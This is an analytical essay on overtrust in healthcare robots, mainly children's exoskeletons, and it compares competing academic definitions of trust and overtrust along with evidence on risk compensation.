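# Overtrust in healthcare robots: what it means, the two ways of accepting risk, and how it differs from reliance

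## Healthcare robots, trust and automation: the background

A girl who has trouble walking comes home from hospital with a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs that assists each step. In the clinic she used it on level floors with a therapist beside her. At home her bedroom is upstairs, and her father has to decide whether to let her use the stairs in it. He has watched it work well for weeks, but never on stairs, and he does not know what its motors do when a foot lands only partly on a step.

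This family is imaginary, but Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) raise the same problem in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*. Their example is HAL, an exoskeleton made by Cyberdyne. When they wrote, the company was already renting it out and promoting it for disabled children to use at home. They point out that a child in hospital would presumably not climb stairs or cross uneven floors in an exoskeleton, but at home she might do both, and might also wear it in the rain. A clinic can require a parent to stay in the room during therapy, or limit the hours a robot runs, but nobody can enforce such rules in a private house.

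If the father says yes because he thinks the frame can do something it can't, he overtrusts it. Overtrust is, roughly, trust that goes beyond what a system can do, and robotics researchers usually tie it to a risk that somebody accepts as a result. The idea draws on older research on trust between people at work and on how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators deal with automation.

### What healthcare robots do

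"Healthcare robot" is a loose term for machines that do very different jobs, and what a person can sensibly trust one to do depends on its job.

Some healthcare robots move a patient's body. *Neurorehabilitation for cognitive and motor recovery* (2026), a review, divides rehabilitation robots into those for the arm and those for the leg. The arm robots are either exoskeletons or end-effector devices, which guide the limb from its far end. The leg robots are gait trainers, which patients use to practise walking in a clinic, and wearable exoskeletons like the girl's. Lifting robots such as RIBA move patients between bed and chair. Patients trust these machines with their weight and joints, and Borenstein and colleagues note that an exoskeleton's weight or size could make its wearer fall.

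Surgical robots also act on the body, but a surgeon directs them. *AI‐Driven Revolution of Medical Robotics* (2026) lists Zeus, an early system whose instruments copied the movements a surgeon made at a set of controls. Surgeons trust such a robot to reproduce their movements accurately, which is a narrower kind of trust than letting it choose the movements. Some newer models, however, add AI-assisted control of the camera.

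Other robots give advice or instructions. A robot therapy coach demonstrates exercises and may set the pace of a session. In *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting*, Kabacińska, Teng and Robillard (2025) describe earlier work in which children with cerebral palsy and their parents readily accepted Nao, a small humanoid robot, as a physical therapy instructor. They also caution that Nao may demonstrate an exercise inaccurately because its joints restrict how it can move. A family that copies the robot exactly could copy the error. Simpler robots give directions to a clinic or remind an older person to take a tablet.

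A third job for robots is monitoring patients. Borenstein and colleagues write that robots could check a patient's vital signs for days at a time and notice whether the patient is awake or has taken a medicine, which is more than human carers can feasibly manage. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025) includes health monitors and fall detectors among nine kinds of robot for older people. Trust in a monitor matters mostly because a nurse or parent who trusts it may stop checking on the patient.

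Other healthcare robots fetch, clean or keep people company. *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* (2026) lists Moxi and TUG, which carry medicines and specimens between hospital units, ultraviolet machines that disinfect empty rooms, and companions such as the seal-shaped PARO, which comforts people with dementia. According to the same paper, most healthcare robots perform a single function. This matters for trust because competence at one task is poor evidence of competence at another. For hospitalised children, *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?* (2026) recommends companion robots as staff-supervised support rather than as a therapy that runs by itself.

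It is hard to establish how many robots are used in care. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that 8,400 surgical robots were sold in 2025, up 57%, and that sales of medical robots as a whole grew 19%. The federation's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) reports that about 16,700 medical robots were sold in 2024, with sales of rehabilitation and non-invasive therapy robots more than doubling. The figures from the two reports cannot be combined into a trend, because the federation samples a different set of suppliers each time and strongly discourages the comparison. It also counts medical robots separately from service robots, so these totals probably exclude hospital delivery robots. Sales also don't measure use. In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction in Pediatric Healthcare*, Leoste, Rakić and colleagues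 (2026) observed 675 visitors near a social robot at Tallinn Children's Hospital. Only 3.1% engaged with the robot when it had no support, compared with 22.6% when there were posters and 38.1% when staff helped.

### Trust as willingness and trust as attitude

Two definitions of trust dominate the research on machines, and they name different things.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes being willing to take a risk from taking it. It also distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish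 the colleague for cheating her. A boss who always lashes out at people who bring bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make his staff more willing to bring it. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers the alternative, is confident, whereas trust requires recognising a risk and accepting it.

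The definition was meant for trust between colleagues, and it fits robots awkwardly. It requires the truster to perceive the other party as acting "with volition". A six-year-old might see a robotic leg frame that way, but an engineer probably wouldn't. A bigger problem is that the definition also requires the truster to recognise a risk. By this standard, a child who has never considered that the frame could topple is confident in it but does not trust it, even though this is the sort of case that worries people who write about overtrust.

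Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This definition applies even if the machine doesn't seem to have a will or the person hasn't noticed the danger, so it covers the child as well as her father. Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence. The father has seen the frame hold his daughter up (belief), feels that it will look after her (attitude) and means to let her climb (intention). Whether she then climbs also depends on circumstances, such as whether the battery is flat.

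In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that the two definitions are compatible because Lee and See describe an attitude and Mayer and colleagues describe an intention. In their model, a person compares what they expect to happen with and without the machine's help, and then is either willing to trust it or refuses. Suppose the father usually carries his daughter upstairs but has hurt his back. He may become willing to let the frame do the work even though his opinion of it hasn't improved. An observer who saw only his decision would wrongly conclude that it had.

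### Calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. If a hypothetical bedside robot detects nine falls in ten, a mother who expects it to catch about that many has well-calibrated trust. She overtrusts it if she expects it to catch every fall, and distrusts it if she expects it to miss half of them. High trust is not a fault in itself, since near-complete trust would be about right for a robot that caught 999 falls in 1,000.

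Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a faulty update cut the robot's detection rate to five in ten and the mother's expectation fell only to eight, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the whole machine. The father's trust lacks specificity. Several weeks of good walking on level floors justify trusting the frame there, but he may also trust it on the stairs, where he has never seen it work. If asked how much he trusted "the robot", he could give an answer that was accurate for level floors but badly wrong for stairs.

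### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines the terms that most later authors adopt for what people do with automation. *Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* means overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or can bias their decisions. This differs from the everyday sense of misuse, such as a teenager trying to jump in an exoskeleton, and would instead describe a parent who stops watching because the exoskeleton has always worked. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned.

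*Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rarely the target event occurs. Say a child falls out of bed one night in 200, and a monitor sounds for no reason one night in 20. Over 200 nights, the parents will get up for about ten false alarms and one real fall. They may well unplug the monitor, even if it never misses a fall.

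*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the machine. This could plausibly happen with staffing in rehabilitation. *Rehabilitation robotics in routine care* (2026) describes an arrangement, common when a service first adopts robots, in which a therapist stays with one patient for the whole session. Having a therapist supervise several patients at once can save labour, but its feasibility depends on the device and how ill the patients are. A manager who assigned four patients to one therapist without considering whether anyone can watch four people would commit abuse in this sense, and the therapist's lapses of attention would then look like misuse. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

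### Patients, parents and clinicians

An adult patient who trusts a robot usually bears the consequences. In the care of children, the person who decides and the person who may get hurt are often different people, and a clinician may also be involved. Kabacińska and colleagues therefore treat children, parents and healthcare providers as distinct groups of users. Mayer and colleagues define trust in terms of the truster's own vulnerability, so their definition fits the father on the stairs only because harm to his daughter would be a loss to him too.

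Borenstein and colleagues describe how trust might go wrong for physicians, parents and children. A physician who has set an exoskeleton for twenty repetitions might see the patient show discomfort but let the session continue, assuming that the machine knows best. A parent might let a robot coach dictate a child's routine despite signs of distress, believing that the robot is the better judge of when to stop. A child might attribute abilities to a robot that it does not have.

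They regard children and their families as especially vulnerable to overtrust. Young children have little experience of robots, mostly from television, the internet and other media, and are less able to reason about the hazards of a complicated device. Teenagers tend to seek risk and may push a machine to its limits. Parents may be too preoccupied to examine what a device cannot do, or too emotionally invested in it as a possible cure. Some may choose a robot over an equally good or better treatment simply because they assume robots are superior, and then follow the treatment less closely.

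The chapter argues for these claims but presents no measurement of how far any child or parent trusts a healthcare robot. It mostly describes what people "may" do and calls the field "largely a nascent area of inquiry". Some of the research it cites on parents concerns stress in parents of autistic children and the burden of caring for a relative with an intellectual disability. This research makes it believable that parents are preoccupied, but the claim that preoccupation leads to overtrust is the chapter's own. Worry could also lead to distrust. A mother who has seen her son fall many times may refuse to let him climb stairs with a frame that could manage them. The Tallinn observations do not settle the question either. Children there engaged with the robot more often than adults in every phase, but a child who walks up to a robot in a waiting room has not yet accepted any risk because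 of it.

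## How overtrust in robots has been defined

Suppose the father in the opening example is wrongly convinced that the exoskeleton can manage stairs. Before he has to decide anything, the family moves his daughter's bedroom downstairs for an unrelated reason, and she never wears the exoskeleton near the stairs. He has overtrusted it by Lee and See's definition, because his trust is too high whatever he does, but not by the definition that Borenstein and colleagues published in 2017, because he has accepted no risk. Later authors are divided on whether overtrust requires accepting a risk, though most give no sign that they meant to disagree.

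### Overtrust as an attitude or a belief

Lee and See (2004) define overtrust as "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities". They treat trust as an attitude, so a person can overtrust a machine without acting on that trust. The attitude is excessive only relative to what the machine can do, so a person whose trust stays the same can start to overtrust a machine if it becomes less capable. Risk is part of this definition only because they define trust in a way that presupposes uncertainty and vulnerability.

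Lee and See treat misuse as a result of overtrust, but are inconsistent about how reliably it follows. In their diagram of calibration, they label overtrust as "leading to misuse", but in the caption they write only that it "may lead to misuse". The caption fits their theory better, because they also hold that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

Two definitions from 2017 describe overtrust in robots as a mistake in someone's beliefs. One is from *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a university dormitory. It defines overtrust as "the unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive or carry risk". This concerns what a robot might do to people, whereas Lee and See were mainly concerned with what a machine can do for them. An unfounded belief can also be true. If a student lets in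 a delivery robot because they believe, without reason, that it is harmless, this definition would count that as overtrust even if they are right. Lee and See's would not, because the student's trust doesn't exceed the robot's capabilities.

The definition fits one of the dormitory results badly. Seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups who identified the robot as a bomb threat helped it anyway. Someone who suspects a bomb does not believe the robot is free of risk, so on a strict reading these people did not overtrust it, even though helping it was the most alarming decision in the study.

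The other definition comes from Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Conceptualizing overtrust in robots*, a chapter on robots that guide people out of simulated emergencies. In their abstract, they give two ways of overtrusting a robot: "misjudging the abilities or intentions of the robot" and "misjudging the risk in the scenario". Both are errors of judgement, which a person could make without taking any action.

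### The two-part definition

Borenstein and colleagues moved the emphasis from what a person thinks to what the person accepts. In their 2017 chapter on robots for children, they define overtrust as a situation in which a person either "accepts risk" because they believe that the robot "can perform a function that it cannot", or "accepts too much risk" because they expect that "the system will mitigate the risk". The first half of this definition can be called the capability clause, and the second the mitigation clause.

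Overtrust on this definition is an act that someone performs because of a belief, whatever the result. The father whose daughter now sleeps downstairs satisfies neither clause, since he has the false belief but has not accepted a risk because of it. If he let her climb because he was too tired to argue, he would expose her to the same risk of falling without overtrusting the frame. He would be overtrusting it if he let her climb because he believed the frame could do it, even if she reached the top by luck.

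Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, repeat the definition almost word for word, with "robot" in place of "system" in the mitigation clause. They call Lee and See's description "the starting point for any research in this area", but object that it was meant for factory automation. In a factory, they argue, overtrust may lead to a breakdown on the assembly line but rarely puts the person who overtrusts the machine in real danger, whereas robots "can and do put people at risk of physical injury". They therefore add a consequence from Parasuraman and Riley's work on misuse, that overtrust "results in a form of misuse that may place the user at increased risk".

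The contrast with automation is weaker than they suggest, since Lee and See's own first examples are an airliner crash and a ship running aground. The extension still makes sense without the contrast, because people who work on safety need a word for cases in which somebody may get hurt. That word doesn't need to cover a parent who overrates a frame but leaves it in the cupboard.

The 2018 article by Borenstein and colleagues does not settle whether accepting a risk is an effect of overtrust or part of it. When they extend Lee and See, they describe overtrust as miscalibrated trust, which leads to misuse and added risk. In the next paragraph, they describe it as the situation in which a person accepts the risk. They call both "this definition", but the two would lead to different research. If accepting a risk is an effect of overtrust, a study of a hundred parents who overtrust exoskeletons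 could find that only ten ever allow anything dangerous. That finding is impossible if accepting a risk is part of overtrust, because the other ninety parents would never have overtrusted the exoskeleton.

Borenstein and colleagues give a further version when they interpret their survey of parents. They suggest that parents may accept risk because they believe that "the combination of the child and exoskeleton" can do something that "the device cannot". This change suits the questionnaire, which asked parents how far they would trust the child in a risky situation, but it allows the parent's belief to be true, whereas the original capability clause required a false belief about what the robot can do. For example, a girl with some strength in her legs might climb a step in an exoskeleton that could not lift her on its own, and a father who thought so would be right. Taken literally, the new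 wording includes him. Borenstein and colleagues surely didn't intend this, since they also describe the risk as one that neither the child's abilities nor the machine's capabilities warrant.

Other researchers have quoted the definition without applying it closely. Xu (2018) quotes both clauses in *Overtrust of Robots in High-Risk Scenarios*, then describes a study comparing a robot therapist with a human one in a rehabilitation game. Participants' movements improved faster with the robot, and they trusted the two therapists equally. Xu takes this as preliminary evidence that people "may blindly follow a robot's guidance". But Xu's account does not indicate that the robot lacked a function the participants believed it had, or that they accepted too much risk. By the definition Xu quotes, people who follow a robot that is helping them are not overtrusting it.

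### What later versions changed

In September 2018 the same three researchers published a new definition of overtrust in a column about self-driving cars and robots in emergencies. Under this definition, a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand "the risk associated with an action" because they underestimate the possible loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake, or both. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition in full.

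The new definition requires a person to misjudge a risk, but no longer to accept it. The father with the downstairs bedroom therefore overtrusts the frame again, provided he has underestimated what could happen on the stairs. The robot doesn't have to lack a function either; it only has to fail more often than he thinks. Elsewhere in the column, the three write that overtrust leads people to tolerate risks they would not normally accept, so accepting a risk is again a consequence of overtrust. They do not say whether the new definition replaces the two-part one.

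The three researchers used the two-part definition again when they and a fourth author surveyed clinicians about children's exoskeletons. Their paper first defines overtrust more briefly, as "a user believing" that a device can "perform a specific function or mitigate a risk when it actually cannot". This shorter version alters the meaning in two ways, but it is probably a convenience and not a change of mind, because the full definition follows in the next section.

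The more obvious change is that overtrust is now defined as a belief rather than an act. This suits surveys, because a questionnaire can record what people believe but not whether they would let a child climb. It also makes overtrust much easier to find, because every parent who overestimates an exoskeleton now counts as overtrusting it, even those who never let their child out of arm's reach.

The other change makes the definition narrower. Under the original mitigation clause, the robot may really reduce the risk, and the person's mistake is to accept too much risk because it does. For example, suppose a frame halves the chance of a fall on each flight of stairs, so the father lets his daughter climb ten flights a day instead of two. Her risk of falling is now two and a half times what it was, even though the frame works exactly as he believes. If that is more risk than he should accept,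 the original definition covers him. The short form doesn't, because he is right to believe that the frame can mitigate the risk.

Aroyo and colleagues make the opposite error when they paraphrase the two-part definition. They omit "too much" from the mitigation clause, so it describes a person who "engages in risky behaviours" because they believe that the robot will help to mitigate the risk. In the original clause, only those words distinguished a mistake from a sensible precaution. The capability clause never included them and doesn't need them, because it already specifies a false belief.

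An example shows what the paraphrase loses. Suppose a girl practises climbing stairs in a clinic while a robotic harness holds her from above. Stairs are risky for her, and her therapist allows them only because the harness will catch her if she slips. Under the paraphrase, the therapist overtrusts the harness even though she is right about what it will do. So does anyone who does something slightly dangerous because a protective device makes it safer, although that is what protective devices are usually for. Borenstein and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because they don't say how much risk is too much, but that is a smaller problem than counting the correct use of safety equipment as an error.

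Aroyo and colleagues also shorten Lee and See's definition to "insufficient calibration" between a system's capabilities and a person's trust. This leaves out the condition that trust exceeds the capabilities, so the phrase covers distrust as well as overtrust. For example, a mother who unplugs a reliable fall monitor because she doesn't trust it also has badly calibrated trust.

Aroyo and colleagues' own definition came out of a half-day Zoom workshop on 4 September 2020, during a conference on robot and human communication. The 25 participants came from fields including law, philosophy, anthropology and robotics engineering. After seven short contributions and a keynote on moral psychology, they were each asked for the main issues, and the moderators grouped their answers. Aroyo and colleagues report that the participants found it hard to state necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust.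 One called it "a very strange concept" because it puts trust on a scale that continues past the best level. They still agreed that overtrust occurs when a system's "expected performance exceeds its actual constraints".

The word "constraints" is puzzling, and the participants presumably meant "capabilities". If so, the workshop returned to something close to Lee and See's position, with expectation in place of trust. The definition omits risk and also physical injury, which was the reason for a separate definition for robots. Aroyo and colleagues add that the participants considered reliance "paramount" to the definition, yet it doesn't mention reliance. Elsewhere they distinguish overtrust from complacency by its "more active meaning", but the activity they describe is assuming that a system can do more than it can, which is still a state of mind. The agreement of 25 people who chose to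 attend a workshop on overtrust is modest evidence of how the field uses the word. Aroyo and colleagues also treat the question as open, and list a better concept of overtrust first on their research agenda.

The table gives the definitions in order of date. Injury is not a condition of any of them.

| Definition | What overtrust is | Must someone accept a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See, 2004 | An attitude that exceeds what the machine can do | No, though trust presupposes vulnerability |
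| Booth and colleagues, March 2017 | An unfounded belief that the robot is harmless and honest | No |
| Robinette and colleagues, August 2017 | A misjudgement of the robot or of the risk | No |
| Borenstein and colleagues, October 2017, repeated in 2018 | An act, performed because of a belief about the robot | Yes, and too much of it in the mitigation clause |
| The same three researchers' column, September 2018 | A misjudgement of the risk of an action | No, but there must be a risk to misjudge |
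| Short form in the clinician survey | A false belief about the device | No |
| Aroyo and colleagues' paraphrase, 2021 | An act, performed because of a belief about the robot | Yes, but any amount will do |
| Aroyo and colleagues' workshop, 2021 | An expectation that exceeds what the system can do | No |

More recent work also approaches overtrust by studying appropriate trust. One example, a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), lists "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance" among its keywords. In ordinary usage, at least, justified trust is different from calibrated trust. If the father had no evidence about stairs but guessed correctly that the frame could climb them, his trust would match what the machine can do and still be unjustified. Booth and colleagues' word "unfounded" would cover his trust, but Lee and See's "exceeds" would not.

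### Where the two-part definition came from

Readers who try to trace the two-part definition to its source will probably reach the wrong paper. The 2018 article by Borenstein and colleagues cites Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper (reference 6) for it. This would make the definition twenty years older than it is and attribute it to two specialists in automation.

Two entries in the reference list seem to have been swapped. In the paragraph before the definition, Borenstein and colleagues name Parasuraman and Riley in connection with misuse and cite number 5, but number 5 in the list is the chapter by Robinette and colleagues. If the two entries changed places, Parasuraman and Riley would support the point about misuse, and the Robinette chapter, which is about overtrust in robots, would support the definition.

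The two works fit this explanation. In their abstract, Parasuraman and Riley discuss misuse without dividing it into two ways of accepting risk. Robinette and colleagues distinguish misjudging the robot from misjudging the risk, which partly resembles the capability and mitigation clauses. But they don't mention accepting a risk in their abstract, so the resemblance is stronger evidence that the chapter is the source of the idea than that it is the source of the wording.

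The 2017 chapter on robots for children is the earliest of these works to print the two clauses in their familiar form. Borenstein and colleagues introduce the clauses with "We use the term", cite nobody for them, and do not list Lee and See among their references, which suggests that they wrote the definition themselves. The chapter by Robinette and colleagues came out on 24 August 2017 and the one on children that October, but Howard and Wagner co-wrote both, so the publication dates are weak evidence of which version they thought of first.

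In the clinician survey, the group describes the definition as its own and says it drew on Parasuraman and Riley. This may be an accurate account of where the idea of misuse came from, or it may repeat the mistake in the earlier paper's reference list. Either way, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner deserve credit for the wording.

Xu makes a similar mistake, quoting the 2017 wording exactly but crediting it to Keith Abney, one of the book's three editors, who did not write the chapter. Aroyo and colleagues write that the September 2018 column used children's exoskeletons as its example, but the column is about emergencies and cars and mentions healthcare robots only in passing.

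Xu's mistake also makes the evidence that people tend to overtrust robots look more independent than it is. Xu cites Abney, Borenstein and colleagues, and Robinette and colleagues for this claim, but Howard and Wagner co-wrote all three works, including the chapter credited to Abney. Xu had also published with Howard, at the university where she and Borenstein worked. The definition's frequent appearance in papers on healthcare robots is therefore weak evidence that separate groups of researchers examined it and found that it suited their work.

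## Two ways of accepting risk because of a robot

In their 2018 article, Borenstein and colleagues illustrate the capability clause with parents who let a child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton because they expect it to protect the child from a fall, although it has no such function. They illustrate the mitigation clause with patients who overexert themselves because they feel that a rehabilitation device has repaired or replaced a lost ability. Neither example fits cleanly under its own clause alone, as it should if the definition works.

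### What each clause requires

The capability clause requires a false belief about what the robot can do, and whether a belief is false can depend on where the person lives. The makers of ReWalk, an exoskeleton for personal use, said it should let people climb and descend stairs, but Borenstein and colleagues note that the stair function was not available in the United States. A user there who tried to climb stairs because of the company's description would have met the clause, but the same belief could have been true in a country where the function was available.

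Whether the mitigation clause applies depends on how much the person attempts, even if the robot works as expected. For example, a girl who kept to the garden path without her exoskeleton might cross a ploughed field while wearing it. The exoskeleton steadies her, but she may still fall more often than she did on the path, because the field adds more risk than the exoskeleton removes.

However, an increase in falls is not always excessive. A child who has always used a wheelchair has almost no chance of tripping, so any walking adds to her risk, but her parents may reasonably think walking is worth a few bruises. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* points out that risk taking can be beneficial. The definition doesn't say how much risk is "too much", and a standard for that would have to account for what the person gains.

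### The jungle gym and the overexerted patient

The jungle-gym parents clearly satisfy the capability clause, because they allow the climb believing that the exoskeleton can protect a child from a fall, a function it lacks. They also satisfy the mitigation clause, because they accept too much risk as a result of expecting the robot to reduce it. The wording of that clause doesn't require the robot to reduce the risk at all. So when people wrongly believe a robot has a protective function, both clauses are likely to apply.

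It is unclear whether the mitigation clause applies to the overexerted patient. The patient has a belief about ability, and the example doesn't mention any expectation that the device will make exertion safer. A man who wrongly thinks that a few weeks in a powered frame have cured his legs overestimates the frame's ability to heal, so his case belongs under the capability clause.

A slightly different patient would fit the mitigation clause better. He knows that his legs are weak, but walking in the frame feels easy, so he trusts it to take the strain and walks for far too long. Exoskeletons can make walking feel easier. *The effects of gait training using powered lower limb exoskeleton robot* describes two people with complete spinal cord injuries who covered two to three times as much ground in six minutes in a powered exoskeleton as in leg braces. They rated the effort at 5 to 6 in the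 exoskeleton and 8 in the braces, and neither fell or reported discomfort. Two people can't represent patients in general, but the result suggests that someone who normally stops when walking feels hard might keep going for longer in an exoskeleton and overexert himself.

Easier walking doesn't necessarily mean less load on the bones. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant fractured both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened the participant and checked that they could tolerate standing for 30 minutes, the minimum the manufacturer recommended. The researchers were uncertain of the cause, but suggested fragile bone and the extra force of heel strikes in an exoskeleton. The participant had done only what the study asked, so this was not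 overexertion of the kind in the example, but it shows that a session a professional considers safe can still be too much for a patient's body.

A patient could also make the same mistake after taking the device off. *Identifying Facilitators, Barriers, and Potential Solutions of Adopting Exoskeletons and Exosuits*, a paper on construction work, warns that workers who regularly use a powered exoskeleton for heavy work may misjudge their own strength and try similar work without it. Guidance from CCOHS, Canada's occupational safety centre, adds that workers in exoskeletons may go longer without breaks or try to lift heavier loads. Both are warnings about what might happen, not findings. A patient who takes off his exoskeleton and then tries to climb out of the bath unaided is an awkward case for the definition, because he isn't using a robot at that moment. He would satisfy the capability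 clause if he thought the robot had healed him, but not if he had lost track of how much it had been helping.

### Repairing the distinction

The capability clause could be reserved for tasks, such as climbing stairs, and the mitigation clause for protection, such as breaking a fall. This division is simple, but it would move the jungle gym to the mitigation clause, whereas Borenstein and colleagues put it under the capability clause. It would also group parents who have imagined a safety feature with the girl in the ploughed field, whose frame does steady her.

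A better fix is to ask whether the robot has the function at all. If it doesn't, the capability clause applies, whether the function is a task or a form of protection. If the robot has the function to some degree, but not enough to justify the risk the person takes, the mitigation clause applies. The jungle-gym parents and the patient who thinks the frame has cured him then come under the capability clause alone. The patient who knows that the motors are helping but relies on them for too long comes under the mitigation clause.

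This distinction works only if people agree on what the robot's function is, which can be hard. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* reports that some exoskeletons can detect a fall and act to reduce the risk of injury. Suppose an exoskeleton softens falls from standing height, and a father counts on it when his son is two metres up, at the top of a jungle gym. If the function is softening falls, the exoskeleton has it to some degree and the mitigation clause applies, but if the function is softening falls from two metres, the exoskeleton lacks it and the capability clause applies. Almost any exaggerated belief about a robot can be restated in this way as a false belief about a narrower function. A sensible convention would be to use the functions that the manufacturer has tested and listed, although some manufacturers will list them vaguely.

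The repair also leaves open whether a function belongs to the robot or to the robot and its wearer together. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* reports on a device that took part in the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. Its users got past many obstacles only by using their arms, torsos and shoulders to make up for what the exoskeleton lacked. A father who watched them might conclude that VariLeg could cross such obstacles, which would be true for the users he saw but could be badly wrong for a daughter with weak arms.

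### Risk compensation

Safety researchers argued about cases like the girl in the ploughed field long before anyone sold exoskeletons for the home. Risk compensation is the claim that people take more risk when something protects them or, as Hedlund put it in a lecture on the theory, that they "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. The mitigation clause is narrower because it applies only when the person accepts too much risk.

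A stronger theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and change their behaviour to maintain it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* warns against confusing this theory with risk compensation, which is an observed behaviour that homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism, might explain. If people always compensated fully, a safer exoskeleton would never make its wearers safer, because they would attempt more until the danger returned to its original level. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued on similar grounds that American car safety standards had made no overall difference. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, later work has shown his results to be wrong.

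Evidence from health research also mostly contradicts the strong version. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), an analysis in the *BMJ*, draws on recent systematic reviews of four measures that critics say make people reckless: helmets for cycling and skiing, circumcision to prevent HIV, preventive drugs against HIV, and vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence that people took more risks, and vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex. The analysis concludes that there is no compelling evidence of risk compensation across whole populations, but accepts that individuals compensate and that people may partly offset a safety measure under some conditions. It also describes driving as one of the most contested areas.

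The review of preventive HIV drugs is weaker evidence than it looks. It compared people who took the drug with people who took a placebo or nothing, and found similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections. But unlike exoskeleton wearers, who always know they are wearing the device, people in the placebo comparisons didn't know whether they had the drug. They couldn't feel safer because they had it, so those comparisons would probably miss risk compensation even if it were common.

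*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets seemed to behave more safely than those without, perhaps because cautious people are more likely to wear one. The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and neither recorded a cyclist riding more dangerously. One measured how closely drivers overtook a cyclist. The other was *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), in which participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those who wore the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests, which included inflating a balloon on a computer screen. Even if this result is sound, it would not be overtrust under the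 mitigation clause, because the participants had no reason to expect a helmet to protect them in these tests.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues count a result as risk compensation only if people who usually ride without a helmet take more risks when they wear one. In a Norwegian experiment they review, regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets, while cyclists who weren't used to helmets rode at about the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reasonably deny that this shows that helmets make people ride faster. But the regular users are the better comparison for a girl who has worn an exoskeleton for a year, because her parents need to know what she attempts in it that she would otherwise avoid.

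Research on face masks gives the theory more support. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from phones and other devices to track Americans' behaviour after their states and counties ordered them to wear masks. People spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and made more visits to restaurants, where the risk of infection was high. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the overall effect was to increase or reduce transmission. However, the *BMJ* analysis found six randomised trials in which wearing masks did not reduce hand washing, although none of them set out to test risk compensation.

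This evidence makes it unlikely that people routinely cancel out the benefit of protection. It is still compatible with the mitigation clause, because a safety measure can help a population even if some people in it accept too much risk.

None of these studies concerns healthcare robots, and there are reasons to expect more compensation with an exoskeleton than with a helmet. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* argues that drivers respond only to safety features they can perceive, so they drive faster with better brakes but not with shatterproof windscreens. Wearers will certainly notice an exoskeleton. More importantly, unlike a helmet, an exoskeleton is meant to let people do things they couldn't do before. Its wearers will almost certainly attempt more, though it isn't yet known whether they will attempt too much.

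### When a parent decides for a child

In the jungle-gym example, the parents hold the false belief and give permission, but the child does the climbing. Risk compensation by adults can also endanger others. Drivers who go faster because they have seat belts and airbags put pedestrians and cyclists at more risk (Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023). But those drivers might also get hurt, whereas the parents at the foot of the jungle gym are physically safe.

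It makes sense to apply the definition to each person separately. If a father forbids the climb and his daughter goes up anyway because she thinks the frame will catch her, only she overtrusts it. If he wrongly thinks it will catch her and tells her to climb, and she obeys without believing him, only he overtrusts it. One parent in the survey by Borenstein and colleagues worried that an exoskeleton would give a daughter "false confidence", which is a fear that the child will overtrust it.

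The closest evidence on how parents make such decisions comes from Morrongiello and Major, in *Influence of safety gear on parental perceptions of injury risk*. They telephoned 54 mothers of children aged seven to nine and asked how much risk they would allow in seven activities, with safety gear and without it. For example, they asked how high a child could go on an indoor climber with and without thick padding on the floor. The mothers would allow more risk with the gear in all seven activities.

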